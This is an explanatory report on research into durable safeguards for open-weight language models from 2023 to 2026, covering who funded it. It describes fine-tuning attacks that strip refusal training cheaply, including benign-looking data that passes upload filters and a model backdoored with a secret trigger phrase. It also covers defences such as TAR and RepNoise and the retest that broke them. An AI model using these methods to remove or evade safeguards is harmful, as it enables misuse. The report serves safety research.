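# Who funded and did the research on durable AI safeguards, 2023 to 2026

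## How safety training is undone, and who worked on the problem in 2023

A durable safeguard is a protection inside an AI model that is meant to keep working after someone with a copy of the model tries to train it away. The need for one became clear in 2023, when companies were publishing capable language models for anyone to download. Researchers found that they could remove the safety training from these models for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. The field calls this tampering, which means changing a model's internal numbers, usually by further training, to remove its protections or add harmful abilities. No known safeguard survives unlimited tampering, so researchers try to increase the data, computing time and skill an attacker needs to remove one.

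### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal training

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in text that contains trillions of them, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. That knowledge includes any dangerous material in the text.

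Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training on chosen examples, each pairing a prompt with a desired answer. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe it as finding a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimizes the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over all the examples. θ is the starting weights, and p is the probability the model assigns to the answer, so minimizing the sum makes the desired answers more likely. The formula is the same whatever the answers contain, so a developer who wants refusals and an attacker who wants compliance can run the same procedure on different examples.

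Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Meta described its version in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied its open model of that name. Meta first gathered hostile prompts with safe answers and added them to its ordinary fine-tuning data. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgements train a scoring model and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. For safety, Meta built a dedicated scoring model and collected harder prompts. Finally, it placed an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of prompts, collected the more cautious answers, and trained the model to give such answers without the instruction.

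These steps make a model more likely to refuse requests that look harmful, but they aren't designed to delete what it learned in pretraining, and that knowledge stays in the weights. The main reason to believe this is that after training on only ten harmful question-and-answer pairs, a model will answer hundreds of other harmful questions. Ten pairs cannot have taught it all those answers. Qi and colleagues took this to suggest that refusal training makes only "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

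Measurements taken during an attack fit that reading. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports that as a small Llama 2 model undergoes harmful training, its error rises on the refusal examples it had learned and falls on harmful answers, including ones outside the training set. The survey calls these changes the "forgetting" of alignment and the "revitalization" of harmful knowledge.

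### What a closed service can do that a download cannot

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 2. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, runs only on its developer's service, and users reach it through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests.

The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, check who its customers are and cut some of them off. It can also withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to revert an update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

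These protections disappear once a model's weights are public. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) reviewed the available substitutes and found a weakness in each. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A licence restrains only people who respect it or whom a court can reach. Vetting each person who downloads a model works until somebody leaks the file, as happened in early 2023 to the first Llama, which Meta had offered only to approved applicants. When these substitutes fail, the only remaining protection is whatever is built into the weights.

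Fine-tuning services fall between closed and open models. In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers customise GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading their own examples, without giving them the weights. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned in a policy brief that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The risks are still not equal, because the company picks the training method and can screen the uploaded examples, mix refusals into them, test the resulting model and shut the account, none of which it can do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

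### Filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Data filtering removes text on dangerous subjects before or during training, so that the model never learns it. An attacker must then teach the model the subject from the beginning, with data that may be hard to find. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists filtering first among possible remedies. Its difficulties are largely practical. The corpus is huge and multilingual, filters throw out harmless documents and miss harmful ones, and a developer may discover a failure only at the end of a long and expensive run. Filtering is also limited in principle, because offensive and defensive computer security draw on much the same knowledge and no filter separates them cleanly. Qi and colleagues warned that a model might generalise to harmful content from mostly suitable text, though they thought filtering could still make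 the result less severe.

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. It costs far less than repeating pretraining, and developers can use it against a danger discovered late. But it is hard to tell whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden, because a model that fails every question on a subject may recover the subject after a little retraining. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) said they knew of no technique that provably removes unsafe capabilities without compromising the model itself. Casper and colleagues still describe knowledge as hard to remove once a model has learned it.

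Tamper-resistant training also starts with a finished model, but it aims to disrupt the attacker's fine-tuning. The developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that a real attempt will be slow or work poorly. The knowledge may well remain in the model, but it becomes harder to recover. One worry is that an attacker may use a method the developer did not think to simulate. Tamper-resistant versions of large language models arrived in 2024, but researchers had already tested the idea on a much smaller scale.

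### The forerunner: "Self-Destructing Models"

Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell and three colleagues at Stanford University posted *Self-Destructing Models* online in November 2022 and presented it at a conference on AI and ethics in Montréal the following August. They assumed that the weights of capable models would sooner or later become widely available, and called for a last layer of defence inside the model. They aimed to make harmful reuse so difficult that an attacker would rather start from scratch than use the released model.

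They turned this into a quantity one can measure. Give the attacker *n* examples of the harmful task and a fixed budget for trying out training settings. Then compute:

gain = (best score starting from the released model) − (best score starting from a model with random weights)

If the gain is zero or negative, the download has saved the attacker no data. Henderson and colleagues also defined a matching measure of computing time, for attackers who have plenty of examples, but left studying it for later.

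The training method, which they named meta-learned adversarial censoring, has two nested loops. The inner loop imitates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for several steps. The outer loop measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the original weights to make it less effective, while preserving performance on a task the developer wants to keep. After many rounds, it should be difficult to teach the model the harmful skill through ordinary fine-tuning.

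The trial used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The team wanted the model to identify a person's profession but tried to block it from identifying the person's gender. The blocked task stood in for an oppressive state sorting people by demographic traits. The team first replaced every pronoun with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender with more than 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 steps of protective training, they attacked their own model. They made 50 attempts with different settings and repeated this search six times.

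The method worked within those limits. With every amount of data tested, the protected model was about as poor a starting point for learning to identify gender as random weights, and it still classified professions well. An older technique, which erases the information from the model without rehearsing the attack, made no visible difference once fine-tuning began, so the protection depended on rehearsal. Simulating 16 steps of the attack was enough to protect against attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps.

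This may not fully carry over to a chatbot. The developer needs to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. The test used ordinary fine-tuning, the kind of attack the model had been trained against, and the researchers left stronger attacks for future work. They also trained the model directly on the desired task, so the test is weak evidence about whether honest users could adapt such a model to other purposes. Lermen and colleagues later wrote that the method required a lot of computation and said it was unclear whether it could be applied to general language models like Llama 2.

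### The attacks of autumn 2023

In October and November 2023, four teams published attacks on the safety training of then-current models. Qi and colleagues worked at Princeton University, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford. Yang and colleagues worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Simon Lermen, who had no affiliation, wrote his paper with two researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), who worked at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, wrote *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*.

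| Team | Model attacked | Training examples | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service | 10 | Under $0.20 | Answers with the top harm rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models of up to 13 billion weights | 100 | One GPU hour | Violations rose from 0–25.5% to 98–99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B, open-weight | Not published | Under $200, one GPU | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
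| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service | 340 | Under $245 (estimate) | Harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 94.9% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each team used its own test questions and definition of failure. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. They ran the same attack on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Training on ten examples, which updated the model's weights only five times, raised the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, from 0.3% to 50%. Training on a hundred examples raised it to 80%.

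The team also found that training data can weaken a model's safeguards even when it contains no dangerous content for a company to catch. OpenAI screened customers' uploads, though as far as the team could tell, its screening did not react to the openly harmful examples. The team then wrote ten examples with no toxic content, designed to pass inspection. Training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Well-meaning customers could also weaken the safeguards by accident. One pass over Alpaca, a widely used public set of everyday instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and another such set, Dolly, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%.

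The same paper tested defences for companies that run such services. Mixing 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples cut the harmful rate from 91.8% to 23%, still more than ten times the original 1.8%. Testing each customised model before anyone uses it can miss a harmful one. The team built a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the ordinary test questions, but to 63.3% of them when the question included a secret phrase. All of these defences require the company to control the training run, so they can't protect downloaded weights.

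Yang and colleagues attacked models from five organisations, showing that the weakness was not specific to Meta's method. They tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and kept all three subjects out of the attack data. On the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, 50 examples produced a violation rate of 93% and 100 examples a rate of 99.5%, whereas safety training had used about 100,000 examples. The attack data were in English, yet the altered model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. It remained almost as useful as before, with its average over six tests of general ability falling only from 55.8 to 55.1.

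That team's hardware couldn't handle larger models. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at its release, using a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a weight matrix *W* directly. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, so that an input *x* produces *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*. This saves enough memory to run the training on one GPU, the processor used to train AI models, and people can share *A* and *B* separately as a small file. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful prompts, and the altered model refused five. Scores on two general benchmarks rose by a hundredth.

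The team withheld its weights, training data and exact method, which was a sensible precaution but makes the result harder to check. It counted refusals, first with a list of stock phrases and then with a human reader, but an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. The team also made an observation that is still relevant: Meta's paper describes safety training and adversarial testing at length but doesn't discuss the possibility of someone removing the safety training by fine-tuning.

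Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest model of the day, resisted the attack no better than other models. In a small test of 59 prompts, it gave about four harmful answers before the attack and 56 after. The attack's estimated cost is partly a guess, because OpenAI had no public rate for fine-tuning GPT-4. Most of the money would go on writing the prompts rather than on computing. The team did the work as part of a testing exercise with OpenAI, which responded by filtering some harmful inputs, but the team's own examples still passed the filter.

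A month later the filter did better, at least on other data. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) reports that the filter blocked every harmful training set tried on GPT-4, but that a benign set passed and raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on the five-point scale. Qi and colleagues had pointed out this way around screening in October.

Open-weight models had no filter to improve, and removing their safety training took less and less computing. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the requirement at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It gives the example of Meta's next large model, Llama 3 70B, which took 30 minutes on a single GPU.

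These experiments show that a model will comply, but much less about how dangerous its answers are. Qi and colleagues conceded that their scores did not account for the size of the harm. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined that danger. At a hackathon, participants posed as attackers seeking a pandemic influenza virus and put the same malicious requests to the ordinary Llama 2 70B and to a copy tuned to remove its safeguards. The organisers concluded that releasing more capable models would allow more people to acquire such agents, however robust the safeguards. Because the study compared two versions of one model, it can show what the refusals withheld but not how much either version adds to an ordinary web search. The forecast also depends on safeguards remaining easy to remove, which research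 on durable safeguards aims to change.

### Who was in the field at the end of 2023, and on whose money

The five teams behind *Self-Destructing Models* and the four autumn attacks came mostly from universities, along with one nonprofit, IBM's research department and one Chinese laboratory. None of the five papers lists an author at a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the leading edge, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. However, OpenAI gave Qi and colleagues free credits for its service and took part in the GPT-4 test.

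The papers' acknowledgements list fellowships, career awards, general research grants and computing time, but none mentions a programme for safeguards that survive tampering. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, paid for part of the GPT-4 study and supported Henderson through a fellowship during both his Stanford paper and his work with Qi. Henderson's co-authors on the paper with Qi thanked the US National Science Foundation, army and navy research offices, Amazon's joint programme with Virginia Tech and their own universities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, lent its computing cluster to Lermen and colleagues.

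Four of the five papers presented attacks, and the one defence designed for models whose weights outsiders hold was tested on a toy model. Qi and colleagues called for more investment in pretraining models with safety mechanisms that are hard to remove. Governments did hardly any of this research themselves. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute only in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

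## The first tamper-resistant models and their failures, 2024

In 2024 researchers applied the idea behind *Self-Destructing Models*, which had been tested on a toy model, to chatbots with billions of weights. In August researchers released the most ambitious attempt, a method called TAR, and claimed that its protection survived thousands of steps of hostile training. By December a team from Princeton University and Google had broken both TAR and a second defence, largely by repeating the original tests with small changes.

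### A public test of hazardous knowledge

Showing that a model has lost dangerous knowledge requires a way to measure that knowledge. At the start of 2024, the big AI companies had private tests for this, each covering a few specific scenarios, but outside researchers had no shared test. Li, Pan and colleagues published one in March, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a data company, jointly supervised the work. The authors also included Anjali Gopal and Nathan Helm-Burger, who had written up the 2023 hackathon on pandemic influenza.

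The first version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The test is a proxy because a public exam on building weapons would itself help people build them. Its questions instead cover expert knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or is part of the dangerous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They did not claim that a model with a high score is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

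The same paper introduced an unlearning method, first named CUT and called RMU in later papers, that changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. The developer trains the model to push its activations in a chosen direction away from their usual values on hazardous text, while staying close to the original model on harmless text. Li and colleagues reported that neither adversarial prompts nor a probe of the activations recovered the hazardous knowledge.

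They designed the method mainly for closed models, whose provider can make the model unlearn a subject before deploying it. It gave much less protection against someone who has the weights. When the team behind TAR applied RMU to a Llama 3 model, the biosecurity score fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 57.7% on average.

### How TAR trains against an attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make a safeguard that such attacks could not undo. Seven of the fifteen authors had worked on WMDP. The team applied its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta chatbot with eight billion weights.

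They assumed an attacker limited to 1,000 to 5,000 training steps, each of which updates the weights once using one batch of examples. They excluded attackers who could spend a sizeable share of the model's original training cost, because those attackers could train a model without safeguards instead.

TAR starts with a simpler safeguard, Random Mapping. The developer assigns a fixed random vector to each word fragment in the hazardous text, then trains the model until its internal representation of the fragment points towards that vector. Used alone, this lowers the biosecurity score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it again to 61.6%. The second phase is meant to prevent that recovery, and it repeats four operations:

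1. The developer takes the current weights and runs a simulated attack from them, with up to 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. The developer shows the tampered model a separate batch of hazardous text and measures how well it predicts that text.
3. From this measurement, the developer works out how to change the starting weights so that the attack would have produced a less capable model.
4. The developer combines that change with a second one that preserves performance on ordinary text, updates the starting weights and discards the tampered ones.

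The main experiments ran this loop 750 times. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimize:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after an attack that starts from θ, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. D_TR is hazardous text, and L_TR is a penalty that is large when the tampered model predicts this text confidently. D_retain is ordinary text, and L_retain is the model's prediction error on that text plus the squared distance between its activations and those of the model before the loop began. The λ values set the balance between resistance and general ability, and the team used 4 for λ_TR and 1 for λ_retain.

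The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had trained their small model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When the TAR team tried this on a large model, the error shot up in the attacker's first few steps and then fell again, so the attack soon recovered. The team switched to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions:

entropy = −Σ p(word) · log p(word)

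The sum runs over every possible next word or fragment, and entropy is highest when the model gives them all equal probability. The model was trained to have high entropy after an attack, because high entropy means the attack taught it nothing. With this objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

The third operation needs an approximation because an exact calculation would have to trace how each of eight billion starting weights affects all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as adding a fixed shift Δ to the starting weights θ, although Δ actually depends on θ. This lets them calculate the correction at the tampered weights and apply it directly to the starting ones. They also save time by measuring at several points along one simulated attack instead of running many attacks of different lengths. The training still needed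 eight high-end GPUs, and the team listed scaling to larger models as an unsolved computing problem.

### What TAR claimed and what it cost

The team tested its models against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000. The version of the paper that circulated in 2024 gave these scores, in percent:

| Subject removed | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
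|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 67.3 | 54.9 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 68.2 | 55.8 |

The first three columns of scores come from WMDP, and the last two come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, excluding those related to the subject removed from the model. Four other methods tested on biosecurity ended up between 57% and 60% after the same attacks, so TAR kept the average far closer to the level of random guessing. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10 to 12 points.

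A developer can trade some tamper resistance for general knowledge. In tests reported in an updated version of the paper, cutting λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised the general knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised the average biosecurity score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

Honest users could still adapt the model, at least in one trial. Training the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But users would have to exclude material on the blocked subject from their data, or the fine-tuned model might perform poorly at everything. The team acknowledged that this would make TAR harder to use.

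The paper also reported that TAR did not withstand the two of its 28 attacks that used low-rank adaptation, the method Lermen and colleagues had used on Llama 2. TAR helped less when applied to refusals rather than knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. The quality of the TAR model's conversation also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

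### SOPHON, Representation Noising and the Georgia Tech papers

Jiangyi Deng and colleagues were working on the same problem, and presented SOPHON at a computer security conference in May 2024. It extended the rehearsal method of *Self-Destructing Models* to small image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images, but it didn't settle whether the method would work on a chatbot. The TAR team had to modify SOPHON substantially before they could use it for comparison on a language model.

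Domenic Rosati and colleagues, including Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University in Canada, developed Representation Noising, or RepNoise. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer, which is meant to leave an attacker nothing to recover. The researchers reported that Llama 2 7B trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They also noted that the defence failed when the attacker used a high learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step.

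At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Tiansheng Huang, Ling Liu and colleagues developed a series of defences alongside their survey of the field. One of the first, Vaccine, adds a term to safety training meant to stop the model's internal representations from drifting when someone later fine-tunes it. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, the Vaccine and RepNoise teams both acknowledged that their methods had very limited robustness. Booster, a later paper in the Georgia Tech series, reported that the published TAR models had partly collapsed and produced degenerate text, a problem the Princeton team was also finding.

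### The retest from Princeton and Google

In December 2024 Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Peter Henderson, who had worked on *Self-Destructing Models*, published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* with eight colleagues (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They retested the models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released, using fine-tuning attacks, the only kind those teams had claimed to resist. They chose these two defences because the papers describing them stated clearly what would count as failure.

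RepNoise's original test code fed the attack data to the model in the same order every time, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to shuffle the data and run each attack five times. At two learning rates from the original study, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as ordinary Llama 2.

They did the same with three attacks from the TAR paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the original report was not false. But for each attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. A real attacker can also run an attack five times and keep the best result.

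The attacks also became more reliable against both defences when the Princeton team replaced the defenders' own training code with a widely used public version. Slightly changing how the learning rate varied during training made the attack on TAR succeed consistently.

The team then examined why some attacks on TAR had failed. In the failed runs, the protected weights produced extremely large updates in the first few steps, the attacker's error jumped, and the model seemed to break. Attacks that got through those steps smoothly recovered most of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues suspected that much of TAR's protection came from this early instability. If so, TAR had kept some of the weakness of its designers' first objective, which they had abandoned because it disrupted only the start of an attack.

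In one test, Qi and colleagues did not tamper with the model and changed only how they asked and scored the WMDP questions. The standard procedure presents a bare question and checks which of the four letters the model rates as most likely. They instead put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person find the answer in the model's full reply. The first TAR model they tested scored above 45% this way, compared with about 25% under the standard procedure. A low WMDP score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because a model can fail to pick the right letter and still write out the right answer.

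While the retest was under way, the TAR team independently released a second model that no longer had this flaw but was worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?", and many of its answers were gibberish. They used an older language model, GPT-2, to score how unnatural the answers were. On this scale, where higher means less fluent, the original Llama 3 scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the second 16.4.

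A wider set of tests revealed more damage than the TAR paper had reported. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

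The TAR team had measured its biosecurity model's loss of ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, on which the loss is about ten points. The loss is far larger on tests that require the model to write out a solution. The last row shows a separate side effect. After training to block weapons knowledge, both models answered other kinds of harmful requests more often, perhaps because the training had weakened their original tendency to refuse.

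The most important experiments used harmless data. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a model has lost information, training on data without that information cannot restore it. But fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning the TAR model only on text that its makers had meant it to keep restored most of its biosecurity score. Both methods seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Jakub Łucki and colleagues, several of whom were also on the Princeton team, reached a similar conclusion about other unlearning methods around the same time.

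### Why a defence can pass one test and fail the next

A defender has to show that every attack within some budget fails, because an attacker needs only one that works. The TAR paper tested 28 attacks and averaged the results in its main table, but for biosecurity, 20 of the attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy, the same as guessing, and two bring it back to 70%. The average is about 28%, which looks like success, but anyone who uses either of those two attacks recovers nearly all of the lost capability. TAR's results somewhat resembled this example, since the two attacks that used low-rank adaptation beat it most clearly. Qi and colleagues argued that for security the worst result matters more than the mean.

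Developers can also end up fitting a defence to the attacks they test it with. The TAR team chose many of its test attacks early in the project and added others when they broke an intermediate version. One two-stage attack raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After the team included a short version of that attack in training, the score after the full attack was 29.7%. The team took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. The result also supports the concern that a defence may fail against attacks its developers did not think to include in training, and an outside tester is likely to try some of these.

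Qi and colleagues allowed that partial protection could be useful. They compared a durable safeguard to a household safe, which may be certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a certificate is useful because it states the tools and the time. They asked developers to be equally specific, to repeat each attack with different random orderings of the data, and to design attacks around the defence under test. They also pointed to research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, where testers had been breaking published defences in much the same way for a decade.

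A larger review by Casper and colleagues reached a similar view in 2026. They wrote that researchers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The reviewers based this estimate on their reading of more than a dozen studies, not on a single experiment. The figures are not directly comparable, because one step usually processes many examples, but the gap is still wide. The reviewers added that models whose defences survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

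Even models that withstand more fine-tuning steps might not stop many attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data could be harder to obtain, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is. Nearly all the tests also involved fine-tuning, so researchers had not yet thoroughly tested tamper-resistant training against other ways attackers can change weights, such as deleting some of them or merging two models.

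### How the defenders answered

Qi and colleagues checked with the RepNoise and TAR teams that they had reproduced the methods correctly, and at the TAR team's request they reported results mainly for the second model. Rosati, Tamirisa, Bharathi and Mantas Mazeika, TAR's main adviser, all commented on the manuscript.

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted two of the criticisms and traced each to a technical error. First, the ordinary text used to preserve the first model's abilities contained a good deal of the biology it was supposed to lose, which explained why the knowledge reappeared in the chat format. They cleaned the data and retrained the model. Second, a standard software component had been overriding the random settings, so the final tests used the attack data in orders the model had already encountered during protective training. When they fixed this, the results of 1,000-step attacks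 varied from run to run, as Qi and colleagues had found.

They maintained that the protection was real against shorter attacks, and that it held for 500 steps against nearly all the attacks they ran, whatever the order of the data. In one comparison, an attacker overcame an older unlearning method, LLMU, in under 20 steps. They also found that rehearsing longer attacks during training made the protection last longer, which suggests that a developer could get more resistance by using more computing. As for the early instability, they answered that the attacked model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, which was the outcome they had trained for. That doesn't rule out the Princeton explanation, since a model that has broken down in the first few steps could also produce nearly random predictions.

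In February 2025 Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper's summary, changing the claimed resistance from "thousands of steps" to "hundreds of steps". They also replaced the statement that tamper resistance was a tractable problem with the more modest one that progress was possible. They had no fix for low-rank adaptation but expected that later work could easily provide one. Their paper and the Princeton team's *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at the same machine-learning conference that year. In the conference version of its paper, the Princeton team warned against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state".

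The RepNoise team had already acknowledged in its paper that high learning rates could defeat the defence, but Qi and colleagues broke it at rates the paper had claimed it could withstand. Rudzicz, who worked on RepNoise, and Hendrycks, one of TAR's two senior authors, later co-wrote the 2026 review that gave the estimate of several hundred steps, as did Henderson, who had helped retest the defences.

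### Who built and who retested

TAR lists authors from six American universities, the security start-up Gray Swan AI, a group called Lapis Labs and the Center for AI Safety, which also provided much of the computing. It lists none from a frontier lab. WMDP had over fifty authors from more than twenty institutions. One of them, Jimmy Ba, gave his affiliation as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Scale AI contributed many more authors, but its business was supplying data to companies that train models.

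Staff from a frontier lab had a larger part in the retest. Four of its ten authors, Nicholas Carlini, Yangsibo Huang, Matthew Jagielski and Milad Nasr, listed Google as an affiliation, though Huang did some of the work as a doctoral student at Princeton. The other six were at Princeton. According to the paper, the Princeton authors ran every evaluation of Llama models. RepNoise and TAR had both modified Llama models, so the Google employees did not run the attacks themselves. They presumably helped design the study, interpret the results or write the paper.

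## What grant programmes asked for and paid for, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025 three funders asked outside researchers for work on removing dangerous knowledge from models (unlearning) or making their safeguards harder to strip. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, included the subject in its *Call for Research Ideas* (2024). In November 2024 the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by AI companies, published an *RFP*, or request for proposals, that named tamper-resistant models. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed unlearning as one of 21 research areas.

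Two broader programmes could also pay for such work. One is Britain's Challenge Fund, for which the UK government announced £5 million. Its rules are on the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. The other is run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which passes on money from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

| Programme | Dates | Money for the whole programme | Size of one grant |
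|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | First submissions due July 3, 2024 | Not stated in the call | Up to $750,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity call | November 18, 2024 to January 20, 2025 | More than $10 million for the fund, across all its rounds | $350,000 to $600,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Closed April 15, 2025, with late entries until July 15 | About $40 million | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | Opened March 5, 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 |
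| FAR.AI | By nomination only | $12 million from Open Philanthropy | Not listed |

Each total covers everything the programme supports, and durable safeguards are at most a small part. Awards are harder to trace than calls for proposals. The AI Safety Fund's latest announcement and FAR.AI's page together list 15 grants, and only one entry mentions fine-tuning attacks.

### CSET looks for options between open and closed

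The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does most of its research in-house. Its grant programme pays outside technical teams to study questions that bear on AI and national security over the long term, according to CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* page. In 2024 CSET asked for ideas on how a developer should decide whether and how to release a new, highly capable model.

CSET argued that public debate treated this decision as simply a choice between publishing the weights and keeping them private, although developers have many options in between. It added that companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were making these decisions privately, which made it hard for outsiders to judge them. The grants were meant to produce tools that smaller developers and outside observers could use too.

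CSET included durable safeguards among prototypes and ideas that blur the line between open and closed releases. Its examples of relevant earlier work included "limiting harmful fine-tuning", for which it cited *Self-Destructing Models* and SOPHON, and "unlearning hazardous knowledge", for which it cited the paper that introduced the WMDP test. The same list included remote audits and structured access, which let outsiders study or use a model without receiving its weights. In this context, a durable safeguard is a way for a developer to publish a model and still keep a little of the control that a closed service would give.

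Applicants to CSET's call could propose an audit system or a position paper instead of building tamper-resistant safeguards, and CSET set no money aside for such safeguards.

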